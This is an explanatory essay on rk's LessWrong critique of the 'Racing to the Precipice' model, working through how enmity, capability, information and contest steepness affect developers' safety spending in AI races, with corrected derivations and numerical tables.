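# rk's Critique of the "Racing to the Precipice" Model of AI Safety Races

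## What does the "Racing to the Precipice" paper claim, and what was rk responding to?

An AI race is a contest between developers (companies, research groups or states) to be the first to build a very powerful AI system. Precautions take time and money, so a team can finish sooner by skimping on them. A team that expects the future to go better under its own AI than under a rival's therefore has a motive to skimp on safety. Its rivals can reason the same way, and each team's cuts give the others a reason to cut further. This is usually called a race to the bottom on safety, and it can happen even when no team is careless or misjudges the danger.

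*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same worry about officials, who might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence for it. Participants who were behind their opponent in the idealised race were more likely to choose unsafe development.

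Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry into a small mathematical model. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published it as an eight-page technical report. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call it foundational and credit it with the first formal account of the race to the bottom in this field. Armstrong and colleagues were more careful, adding in the abstract of the 2016 journal version that the results point towards safer AI development "should these results persist in more realistic models".

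Five years after the report, on 12 November 2018, rk, a user of the online forum LessWrong, published *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*. Nuño Sempere shared much of the work. The post drew modest attention, with 21 points and 12 comments in one archive listing, while a post from three days later had 209 points.

rk wrote the post to address the general worry about a race to the bottom, and built a toy model to capture it. rk looked at the 2013 paper only after writing up the argument, and compared the two in a few lines at the very end. The post became a critique of the paper mainly through those lines and through Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who compared the two texts a week later in the *Alignment Newsletter*.

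rk's opening paragraphs offer a reason why teams might not race to the bottom. A team may fear an unfriendly AI (one that is a disaster for everyone) more than a rival's friendly AI (one whose deployment turns out well), in which case extra speed may not be worth the loss of safety. The 2013 model already represents this consideration with a number.

### The model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) describe in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* as the speed that its talent, money and other resources would allow if it took no precautions. Each team's capability is drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ.

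Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety (c − s), and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. For example, a team with capability 1.4 and safety 0.9 scores 0.5, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 1.0 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.7.

The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect the outcome. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Bova and colleagues give the example of e = 0.4, where another team's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster and so worth 0.6. Armstrong and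 colleagues mention enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to seeing its rival win, but leave them aside.

Because safety always ranges from 0 to 1, the maximum capability µ determines how far a team can make up for lower capability by cutting safety. If µ is 0.1, cutting safety by slightly more than 0.1 is enough to overtake any rival that has not cut its own, however capable that rival is. If µ is 10, a team that abandons safety altogether makes up only a tenth of the capability range. The higher µ is, the more the race depends on skill and resources rather than recklessness.

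To predict what the teams will choose, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues explain the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would both rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium because neither friend gains by leaving alone, even though one of them would prefer the other shop. An equilibrium is therefore stable but need not be good. In the race, the teams might reach one gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts, until no team wants to cut further.

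### What the teams know

How much the teams cut safety precautions depends on what they know about their own and each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three assumptions about that knowledge.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams are in the same position and choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

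- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra win brings a gain of es. The expected gain is ε × es/µ.
- In the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway, its AI is now riskier by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

A team stops benefiting from further cuts to safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Enmity lowers safety because teams gain more from beating a rival. Extra teams lower it because a team that will probably lose anyway has little success to put at risk. Armstrong and colleagues thought total ignorance was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be.

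**Each team knows only its own capability.** The same balance holds, but both sides of it now depend on the team's capability x. The solution is s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1. With two teams and full enmity, each team sets its safety at half its capability. Weaker teams take more risk because they have less to lose. A team wins only if all its rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. This is small for a weak team, so a riskier AI reduces its expected payoff only slightly. A strong team will probably win without taking extra risk, so it has more to lose. Below the ceiling, safety rises more slowly than capability (for any enmity above zero), so the most capable team still wins.

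**Everyone knows every capability.** Only the top two teams matter here, particularly the gap Δ between their capabilities. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up must lower its own safety to just below s − Δ, which makes winning worth about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, the highest safety at which the runner-up has no incentive to overtake, or full safety if Δ ≥ e.

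When the race is close, the leader takes large risks. With full enmity and a gap of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. The runner-up takes no precautions and ties with the leader, so the leader would lose if it were even slightly more careful. This result requires counting a tie as a win for the leader.

Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might deal out gives the total risk of disaster:

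| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| All capabilities | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

Suppose two teams have full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2. If neither team knows any capability, the formula for safety gives 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the winner's safety is half its capability. The larger of two random draws between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. If both teams know both capabilities, the gap between them is below 1 in three races out of four, the leader cuts safety in all of those, and the average risk is 5/12,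 or about 42%. The technology and the hostility are the same in all three cases, so the added risk comes from knowledge alone.

### What raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues draw four conclusions, about the importance of capability, enmity, the number of teams and information. Their formulas give these risks for a handful of races:

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
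|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Risk falls as capability becomes more important. With two teams at full enmity, halving µ from 2 to 1 raises the risk under total ignorance from zero to one half. As µ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about this, since µ depends largely on the technology, but they suggested steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings small returns.

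Risk also falls as enmity falls. With two teams and µ = 2, halving the enmity nearly halves the risk in both of the cases where the risk is not already zero. The authors were more hopeful about intervening here, and proposed building trust between nations and groups, sharing technology, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. Teams on better terms might even agree to leave the equilibrium.

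More teams usually mean more danger. If no team knows any capability, five teams at full enmity and µ = 2 are in much more danger than two. But "Racing to the Precipice" notes an exception that the short version of its argument tends to leave out. When each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, extra teams make the race safer. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and with more teams it is less likely that even the best one is weak. The paper gives little support to splitting teams up as a policy, since this would help only in very specific situations and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other.

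"Racing to the Precipice" is memorable for its surprising conclusion that the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. The paper calls this an information hazard, a case in which people would be better off not knowing something. Its abstract goes further and states that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, but the body of the paper concedes that this is too strong. With two teams, enmity 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when everything is public. Under the paper's formulas, full publicity is the safer of these two conditions at any enmity below 1, provided µ is small enough.

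At high µ the order reverses, because the danger falls much more slowly when everything is public. In that case, a dangerous winner requires only that the runner-up be close behind, and the probability of that shrinks like 1/µ. When teams know only their own capability, a dangerous winner requires every team to be weak at once, and that probability shrinks like 1/µⁿ. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advised more sharing where capability matters little and enmity is low, and more secrecy elsewhere, but warned that secrecy can hinder trust.

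### How rk placed the two models

In the closing comparison, rk describes how to get from the post's model to the 2013 model. The post's model has two players, a probability f that a given player deploys first, and a fraction α that expresses how much a player values the rival's friendly AI relative to its own. Enmity, e, measures the reverse, so α = 1 − e. To get the 2013 model, one chooses particular values for f and α, allows more than two teams, adds a distribution of capabilities, and hides some of those capabilities from some of the teams. Because the last three steps are additions, the post contributes a general f but nothing on the number of teams and very little on information.

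The 2013 model uses a very crude f, under which the team with the higher score is certain to win once capabilities and safety levels are fixed. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also singles this out as a strong assumption. rk saw in it the same sudden jump from losing to winning that drives the toy model in the post, and remarked that uncertainty about others' capabilities has somewhat the same effect as leaving the race partly to luck.

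## Why does safety collapse when the bigger spender always wins, and what changes when winning is a matter of chance?

In the first of the two models in *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, both teams race even if they would much rather see a rival's friendly AI than a disaster.

Two players with equal resources each choose what fraction to spend on capabilities, and the rest goes to safety. Whoever spends more on capabilities always wins. The probability that the winner's AI is friendly rises smoothly with the winner's safety spending. rk assumes at first that losing is as bad as disaster, so a player benefits only if it wins and its AI is friendly.

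rk pictures the players' choices as a point in a square, with one player's capability spending along each side and a player's payoff as the height of a surface above it. The surface has a cliff along the diagonal, where the two players spend the same. On one side of the diagonal the player certainly loses, and on the other it certainly wins. A player at the foot of the cliff can get to the top by spending a tiny bit more on capabilities, and then its rival can do the same.

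### Why valuing the rival's success doesn't stop the race

rk says the assumption that a rival's friendly AI is worth nothing doesn't cause the collapse in safety, but leaves out the proof, which is short.

Suppose each player values its own friendly AI at a, the rival's friendly AI at b, and a disaster at 0, with a greater than b. If both spend the same amount on capabilities, either AI has a chance s of being friendly, and if a coin flip settles the tie, each player's expected payoff is (a + b)s/2. A player that spends slightly more wins for certain, and its AI is only slightly less likely to be friendly, so its expected payoff is nearly a·s. The gain is about (a − b)s/2, which is positive whenever s is above 0.

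For example, suppose a = 1, b = 0.9 and s = 0.5. The tie is worth 0.475 and a tiny overspend is worth almost 0.5. This player barely minds losing, yet still gains by overspending as long as it lowers the chance of friendliness by less than 2.5 percentage points.

Unequal spending isn't stable either, because the loser would gain by outspending the winner, and the winner could spend less on capabilities and still win. Spending is stable only when both players put everything into capabilities, because then neither can outspend the other or gain by spending less.

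The same pattern appears in price wars. If two shops sell identical goods and every customer goes to the cheaper one, each shop gains by undercutting the other by a penny, until prices barely cover costs. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox.

rk's point also holds in the 2013 model. When every capability is public, the leader's safety is Δ/e, its capability lead divided by the enmity between teams. Two equally capable teams therefore take no precautions at any enmity above zero, whether it is 1 or 0.01.

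rk's diagnosis is that "finite always beats infinitesimal". At the cliff, a vanishingly small increase in the risk of disaster buys a sudden jump in the chance of winning. The trade pays however much worse a disaster is than a rival's victory, provided that the difference is finite and the player has some preference for winning.

rk mentions two unrealistic assumptions behind this. One is that players can adjust their spending as finely as they like, when no lab could really move a billionth of a researcher's effort from safety to capabilities. The other is that the bigger spender never gets unlucky. rk drops only the second.

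Limiting players to fixed spending steps would protect safety only if the steps were large. Suppose the chance of friendliness equals the share of the budget spent on safety, s, and players can move money only in steps of size d. A tie is stable when neither player would gain by moving one more step away from safety. This happens when s ≤ 2d/(1 − b/a), where b/a is the value of a rival's success relative to one's own. If that ratio is one half and each step is 5% of the budget, the race stops at 20% safety at best. With steps of 1%, it stops at 4% at best.

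### A smooth chance of winning

In rk's second model, player 1 deploys its AI first with probability f, which depends on both players' resources and how they divide them. As player 1 spends more on capabilities, f rises gradually. One of the players always deploys first, so player 2's chance is 1 − f. The AI deployed first is friendly with probability s₁ if it is player 1's and s₂ if it is player 2's. The players' spending affects the probability of good outcomes, but not their value.

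Player 1's expected payoff is

v = f·a·s₁ + (1 − f)·b·s₂

Now suppose player 1 moves a small amount from safety to capabilities while player 2 stays put. Writing a prime for the rate of change, the payoff changes at the rate

v′ = f′·a·s₁ + f·a·s₁′ − f′·b·s₂

The first term is the value of the extra wins. The second is negative because s₁ falls, so the races player 1 would have won anyway now carry more risk. The third is the value of the rival's successes that player 1's extra wins displace.

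The move pays if v′ is above zero, which means

f′·(a·s₁ − b·s₂) > −f·a·s₁′

Dividing both sides by f′·a·s₁, and writing α for b/a and β for s₂/s₁, gives rk's result:

(−s₁′/s₁) / (f′/f) < 1 − αβ

A commenter on the post checked this derivation and confirmed it.

The numerator is the relative decrease in the chance of friendliness, and the denominator is the relative increase in the chance of winning. The product αβ is player 1's expected value if the rival wins, as a fraction of its expected value if it wins itself, so 1 − αβ is the fraction it loses when the rival wins. Cutting safety benefits player 1 only if the chance of friendliness falls by less than 1 − αβ percent for each percent gained in the chance of winning.

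Suppose a team could raise its chance of winning from 40% to 44%, a relative increase of 10%, by letting its chance of friendliness fall from 50% to 48%, a relative decrease of 4%. The ratio is then 0.4. Suppose also that the rival has a 50% chance of friendliness. If the rival's success is worth half as much to the team as its own (α = 0.5), the right-hand side is 0.5 and the team should cut safety. If the rival's success is worth 70% as much, the right-hand side is 0.3 and the team should not cut safety. With a = 1, the cut raises the team's expected payoff from 0.350 to 0.351 in the first case and lowers it from 0.410 to 0.407 in the second.

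The right-hand side can't exceed 1, even for a team that sees no value in its rival's success. Such a team maximises f·s₁, the chance that it both wins and builds a friendly AI. If raising its chance of winning by 1% would lower its chance of friendliness by more than 1%, a team should not make the trade, however much it hates its rival.

The inequality also shows why safety collapses at the cliff, where a tiny amount of extra spending produces a large increase in f. There f′/f is infinite, so the left-hand side is zero, which is less than 1 − αβ whenever αβ is below 1. This means neither the value of the rival's success nor the rival's safety can stop the race unless their product reaches 1. When f rises gradually, both matter even if their product is below 1.

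The result gives the best direction for one player to change their choice while the other player's choice stays fixed, hence the "incentive gradients" of the title. To find a Nash equilibrium, we need a pair of choices at which the two sides of the inequality are equal for both players.

### Recovering the 2013 equilibrium

rk states that the 2013 model is a special case of this one but doesn't show it. The claim is easiest to check in the case where no team knows any capability.

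Each of the n teams then wins with probability f = 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues calculated that cutting safety by ε raises that probability by ε/µ. The increase is gradual because the gap between the teams' capabilities is unknown, and a small cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost narrowly. So f′ = 1/µ, and f/f′ = µ/n.

The other substitutions are simple. Safety in the 2013 model is itself the probability of success, so s₁′ = −1. The teams are equally safe, so β = 1. And α = 1 − e. With the two sides equal, rk's condition becomes

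(1/s)·(µ/n) = 1 − (1 − e) = e

which gives s = µ/(en), the equilibrium in the paper. If µ is greater than en, the left-hand side is larger than e even at full safety. No cut pays in that case, which is why the paper has a ceiling of 1.

The same method works when each team knows only its own capability x, provided β refers only to the rivals a team would overtake by cutting its safety slightly. Those rivals are very slightly more capable than the team and have practically the same safety level, so β equals 1 again. The ratio f/f′ is now x(1 − s′(x))/(n − 1), where s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability, and the balance condition gives s = x/(en − e + 1), as in the paper.

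The method fails when everyone knows every capability, because the chance of winning then jumps at a tie and has no rate of change there to put into the inequality. Emery-Xu and colleagues address this gap with a model of two states racing to build a dangerous technology, in which the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. They prove that as the role of luck shrinks to nothing, the leader's safety converges to the 2013 paper's solution.

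So rk is right about how the models are related, but talk of a cliff exaggerates the difference between them. Although the higher score always wins in the 2013 model, teams that don't know one another's capabilities see their chance of winning change smoothly with the level of safety they choose. A small change in safety can turn a certain win into a certain loss only when all capabilities are public.

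Ignorance doesn't guarantee safety either. The smaller µ is, the faster a team's chance of winning rises as it cuts safety. As µ approaches zero, this rise becomes a sudden jump again, so equilibrium safety falls to zero.

### How much luck is enough?

Making f continuous removes the infinite reward for a tiny overspend, but the reward can still be very large. rk's post doesn't work out an equilibrium for any particular f, so the following example is not from the post. Let r₁ and r₂ be the shares that two equal teams spend on capabilities, and let team 1's chance of winning be

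f = r₁ᵐ / (r₁ᵐ + r₂ᵐ)

The exponent m controls how steeply the chance of winning rises with spending. Let the chance of friendliness be 1 − r, the share spent on safety.

If both teams spend r on capabilities, the relative increase in the chance of winning is m/(2r) per unit of spending, and the relative decrease in friendliness is 1/(1 − r). The teams are equally safe, so β = 1 and the balance condition is

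2r / (m(1 − r)) = 1 − α

which gives r = m(1 − α)/(2 + m(1 − α)). No larger change in spending does better than staying put, so this is a true Nash equilibrium.

| Exponent m | Chance of winning with 10% more capability spending than the rival | Safety if α = 0.5 | Safety if α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 59% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 99.99% | 0.04 | 0.17 |
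| No luck at all | 100% | 0 | 0 |

In the first four rows, a team's chance of winning changes continuously with its spending, but at m = 100 the teams behave almost as if the bigger spender always won. Even at m = 10, where a team that outspends its rival by a tenth still loses more than a quarter of the time, a team with α = 0.5 accepts a 71% chance that its AI is unfriendly. To protect safety, the chance of winning must rise gradually with spending, not just continuously.

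The last two columns also show that raising goodwill towards the rival (α) from 0.5 to 0.9 more than doubles safety at m = 10 but has no effect in the last row. In the formula, m and 1 − α appear only as a product, so halving m, the steepness of the contest, has the same effect as halving 1 − α, which is what a team loses when an equally safe rival wins.

In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya survey how economists turn effort into chances of winning, in settings from lobbying to patent races, and describe the formula for f as the most commonly used form. It can be derived by assuming that each contestant's performance is a noisy function of its effort. With an exponent near zero, the contest is close to a lottery. As the exponent goes to infinity, the highest effort always wins and a coin flip settles ties between two contestants, as in rk's first model.

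Jia and colleagues note that economists often keep the exponent at or below 1, because above that there may be no equilibrium in which players choose without randomizing. In an ordinary contest the loser's effort is wasted, so a high exponent can tempt people to drop out. An exponent of 100 doesn't cause that problem here, because neglecting safety harms a team only if it wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call steepness "decisiveness" and find that it has the same effect in a model much closer to the 2013 paper's. They keep that paper's payoffs and random capabilities but make the chance of winning depend smoothly on the difference between the two states' scores. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, equilibrium safety is µ/(2eD), where D equals 1 when the higher score always wins and shrinks towards zero as luck matters more. This is rk's condition with f/f′ = µ/(2D).

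With full enmity and µ = 1, the 2013 model gives two ignorant teams a 50% risk of disaster. Under the formula from Emery-Xu and colleagues, the risk falls to about 42% if a team with a 0.1 lead in score wins 73% of the time, and to about 31% if it wins 62% of the time. If the same lead wins only 55% of the time, both teams choose full safety and the risk is zero.

They prove that risk always rises with decisiveness when states know nothing or know only their own capability, unless the risk is already zero. When everything is public, they prove only that risk is higher if the bigger spender always wins than if winning is pure chance. In their simulations, risk climbs sharply as decisiveness increases, then dips slightly when decisiveness is very high. Roussel and colleagues report a related pattern for states choosing between racing and pausing, in which moderate uncertainty makes pausing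 rational under a wider range of conditions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the first atomic bomb as a historical example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast fairly accurately how much longer the bomb would take, and it spent heavily on the project. This sequence fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have raised the stakes of losing regardless of any change in decisiveness.

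The most recent numbers come from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models three AI labs competing for a commercial prize. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. The share devoted to safety research is fixed, so the danger of racing is that powerful systems arrive before safety knowledge has had time to build up. A sensitivity parameter sets how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, from a pure lottery to winner-take-all.

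| Sensitivity of the contest | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (a lottery) | 0.33% | 12% |
| Half the baseline | 8% | 49% |
| Baseline | 50% | 75% |
| Twice the baseline | 95% (the maximum possible) | 81% |

These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chooses the baseline sensitivity so that racing labs spend the assumed 50% on research. The exercise does show that labs can race recklessly even when a large lead is far from a guarantee of winning. At the baseline, labs still race at full speed, although a lab a full year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize only 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

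## In which races should a team spend more on safety?

In *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, rk applies the inequality to four kinds of race. Only the analysis of the first is mostly correct, although the advice sounds sensible for all four. In the other three, rk overstates a condition, picks the wrong value for β and makes an algebraic mistake.

The rule is the same throughout. A team should move resources from safety to capabilities only if

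(−s₁′/s₁) / (f′/f) < 1 − αβ

where α is the relative value of the rival's success and β is the rival's relative safety. If the right-hand side is zero, no sacrifice of safety pays. If it is below zero, the team should turn down a better chance of winning even if it costs no safety at all.

### When disaster is far worse than losing

rk's example is a race in which the default outcome resembles an s-risk, a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Next to that, it hardly matters which team's friendly AI comes first, so α is close to 1.

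This happens because rk's payoff scale sets disaster at zero. Suppose a team values its own success at 100 and its rival's at 50. If a disaster is worth 0, α is 0.5. If a disaster is worth −10,000, the team's own success is 10,100 better than disaster and its rival's is 10,050 better, so α is about 0.995, even though the team likes its rival no more than before.

If the two teams are equally safe, the right-hand side is now about 0.005. The team should cut safety only if it loses less than 0.005% of its chance of friendliness for each 1% it adds to its chance of winning, so in most races it should not cut safety at all.

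Teams can still find trades that good in a very steep contest. Under the contest formula with exponent m, two equal teams with α = 0.995 choose a safety level of 0.98 when m = 10 and 0.80 when m = 100. With α = 0.5, they choose 0.29 and 0.04 respectively.

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a similar answer when no team knows its own capability or any other team's. With two teams and µ = 0.5, its formula gives a safety level of 0.25 at full enmity, and full safety once enmity falls to 0.25 (α = 0.75).

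Roussel and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different model, in which two states each either race, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The harm from losing control of the AI, C, can exceed the value of winning. If a catastrophe counts as −C, then α = 1 − W/(1 + C), so even in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1), C = 9 gives α = 0.9. When C is high enough, pausing is each state's best choice whatever the other does. They also find conditions under which each state would pause only if it expected the other to pause too. rk's inequality can't show this dependence because it holds the rival's choice fixed.

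In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for a winner-takes-all race over when to deploy. A player that waits is still harmed if its rival's AI causes a catastrophe, so this harm is the same whether it waits or deploys and doesn't affect its decision. In rk's terms, this is roughly a race where s₁′ is zero. Holding back makes nobody safer, so any preference for winning is enough reason to rush. The severity of a disaster gives a team reason to hold back only if its own caution makes the disaster less likely.

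A team with α = 1 may also race because it thinks its own AI is safer. If its AI has an 80% chance of being friendly and the rival's has a 40% chance, β and the right-hand side are both 0.5. rk describes the right-hand side, not quite accurately, as the relative increase in the risk of unfriendliness if the rival wins. It is the relative decrease in the chance of friendliness, which halves in this example, while the risk of unfriendliness triples from 20% to 60%.

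### A cautious rival

rk next supposes that the rival is many times safer than the team, so that β is above 1, and concludes that the team should move resources away from capabilities. This follows if α is 1, as it nearly was in the previous case. In general, the right-hand side is negative only if αβ is above 1.

Since β is s₂/s₁, the condition αβ > 1 is the same as αs₂ > s₁, which means the team would rather the rival won.

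Suppose a team has a 40% chance of friendliness and values its rival's success half as much as its own (α = 0.5). If the rival has a 70% chance of friendliness (β = 1.75), the rival's victory is worth 0.35 to the team, while the team's own victory is worth 0.40. The right-hand side is 0.125, so the team would still benefit from cutting safety if the loss of friendliness were small enough relative to the gain in its chance of winning. If the rival's chance of friendliness is 90%, its victory is worth 0.45 to the team and the right-hand side is −0.125. Cutting safety would then hurt the team both by making its own AI riskier and by making it more likely to beat a rival that it should want to win.

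If the team acts on this preference for the rival by spending more on safety, s₁ rises. Once s₁ passes 0.45, the team would again rather win, and it faces the usual trade-off. A team whose own AI has at least an α chance of being friendly never prefers to lose, because a win by even a perfectly safe rival is worth only α to it.

OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) before OpenAI does. The two adjectives correspond to a high α and a high β. The commitment would typically apply once the project has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. In rk's model, whether a team should want its rival to win doesn't depend on how close the rival is to succeeding. The model also can't represent assistance,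 because each player can only divide its own resources between safety and capabilities.

### A lone developer with a deadline

rk also considers a single developer trying to build AI by a fixed date, with failure in the role of the rival. If the developer misses the date, the world carries on as it was. rk treats this as reality "certainly" deploying a friendly AI that changes nothing. Then α is the value of carrying on, as a fraction of the value of a successful AI now. It includes the chance that someone builds a friendly AI later.

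rk sets β to 1 here, which conflicts with the post's own definitions. If the alternative is certain to be friendly, s₂ is 1, and β is s₂/s₁, or 1/s₁. The right-hand side should therefore be 1 − α/s₁ rather than 1 − α. Neither the post nor its comments contain this correction, but it is easy to check from the payoff. With a successful AI worth 1, the developer's expected payoff is

v = f·s₁ + (1 − f)·α = α + f·(s₁ − α)

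If s₁ is below α, increasing the chance of deploying by the deadline makes things worse. The developer should then do only safety work, and should let the deadline pass without deploying if that work can't raise s₁ above α.

Suppose the developer's AI has a 60% chance of being friendly and the status quo is worth 0.7. With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0.3, and some cuts to safety look worthwhile. With β = 1/0.6, it is about −0.17, and none do. A direct calculation confirms the second result: raising the chance of deployment from 50% to 60% without reducing safety lowers the expected payoff from 0.65 to 0.64. Setting β to 1 amounts to assuming that the status quo has the same 40% chance of disaster as the developer's AI.

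The error makes rk's advice too permissive. rk says a lone developer should do only safety research if α is larger than 1, meaning that carrying on is better than a successful AI now. Under the corrected rule, α only has to be larger than s₁. rk's threshold of 1 would be right if α were the value of carrying on divided by the expected value of deploying, which accounts for the risk (0.7/0.6 in the example), but the post divides by the value of a success.

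How much this matters depends on α, and people can reasonably choose almost any value for it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the same comparison for people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would raise this to about 1,400 years by ending ageing. Launching it at once then increases life expectancy if s₁ × 1,400 is greater than 40. This is the rule s₁ > α with α at about 0.03, and it allows a risk of up to 97% that everyone dies. If the AI added only 20 years, α would be two thirds and the limit would be about 33%.

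Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations. Someone who counts them, and who thinks a later attempt would have a 90% chance of going just as well, would put α near 0.9 and accept a risk of at most 10%. rk likewise thought that α depends mostly on whether people in the future will be better or worse able to build a friendly AI. A developer has reason to wait if it expects wiser successors, and to press on if it expects growing instability.

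A real developer could also wait to deploy until its AI is safer. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a single actor chooses when to deploy. Deployment gets safer each year, but other threats might wipe out humanity in the meantime. The best time to deploy is when the relative growth rate of the chance of a safe deployment equals the yearly rate of extinction from those other threats. This is rk's condition with α = 0, because humanity gets nothing from waiting if it goes extinct.

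If deployment risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the actor should wait until deployment risk falls to about 1%. A government that feared for its own survival and put the background risk at 1% a year would deploy once the risk fell to about 9%. The post therefore concludes that a new safety technique that cut deployment risk from 12% to 8% could prompt such a government to deploy, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

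In Bostrom's own timing model, people die of ordinary causes while they wait, so waiting does more harm. The best delay is usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. It is longest when safety improves fairly slowly. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it barely improves, waiting does little to reduce the risk.

### A reckless rival

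Cutting safety is easiest to defend in the last case, where the rival is very likely to finish first and very likely to build an unfriendly AI. rk asks whether a careful team should speed up, and the answer printed in the post is wrong.

The careful team starts with a chance p of winning and a chance q of building a friendly AI if it wins. The rival's chance of friendliness is ρq, where ρ is less than 1. (The post calls this ratio r, a letter that already stands for a share of spending.) As the careful team moves resources to capabilities, its chance of winning rises linearly from p to 1/2 and its chance of friendliness falls linearly from q to ρq. Both reach these final values when the team divides its resources exactly as the rival does.

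rk's rule is that the team should speed up if q − p < 1/2. The line just above it in the post has

(1 − ρ)q / (1/2 − p) < 1 − ρ

which simplifies to q + p < 1/2, so the minus sign is a slip. The commenter who had confirmed the general inequality found a more serious mistake in that line: the q on the left should be a p. Over the whole move, the team's chance of friendliness falls by (1 − ρ)q, which is 1 − ρ relative to its starting value. Its chance of winning rises by 1/2 − p, or (1/2 − p)/p in relative terms. Dividing the first by the second gives the correct left-hand side. If the team doesn't mind who builds a friendly AI (α = 1), the right-hand side is 1 − ρ, and the condition is

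(1 − ρ)p / (1/2 − p) < 1 − ρ

The factor 1 − ρ cancels, leaving p < 1/4. The team should speed up if its chance of winning is below a quarter, and q doesn't matter. rk replied "Yes, you're quite right!" and derived the same threshold a different way.

Consider a team with a 10% chance of winning and an 80% chance of friendliness, facing a rival whose chance of friendliness is 20% (p = 0.1, q = 0.8, ρ = 0.25). These are its prospects as it moves towards the rival's allocation:

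| Chance of winning | Team's chance of friendliness | Expected value if α = 1 | Expected value if α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 80% | 0.260 | 0.080 |
| 25% | 57.5% | 0.294 | 0.144 |
| 32% | 47% | 0.286 | 0.150 |
| 40% | 35% | 0.260 | 0.140 |
| 50% (copies the rival) | 20% | 0.200 | 0.100 |

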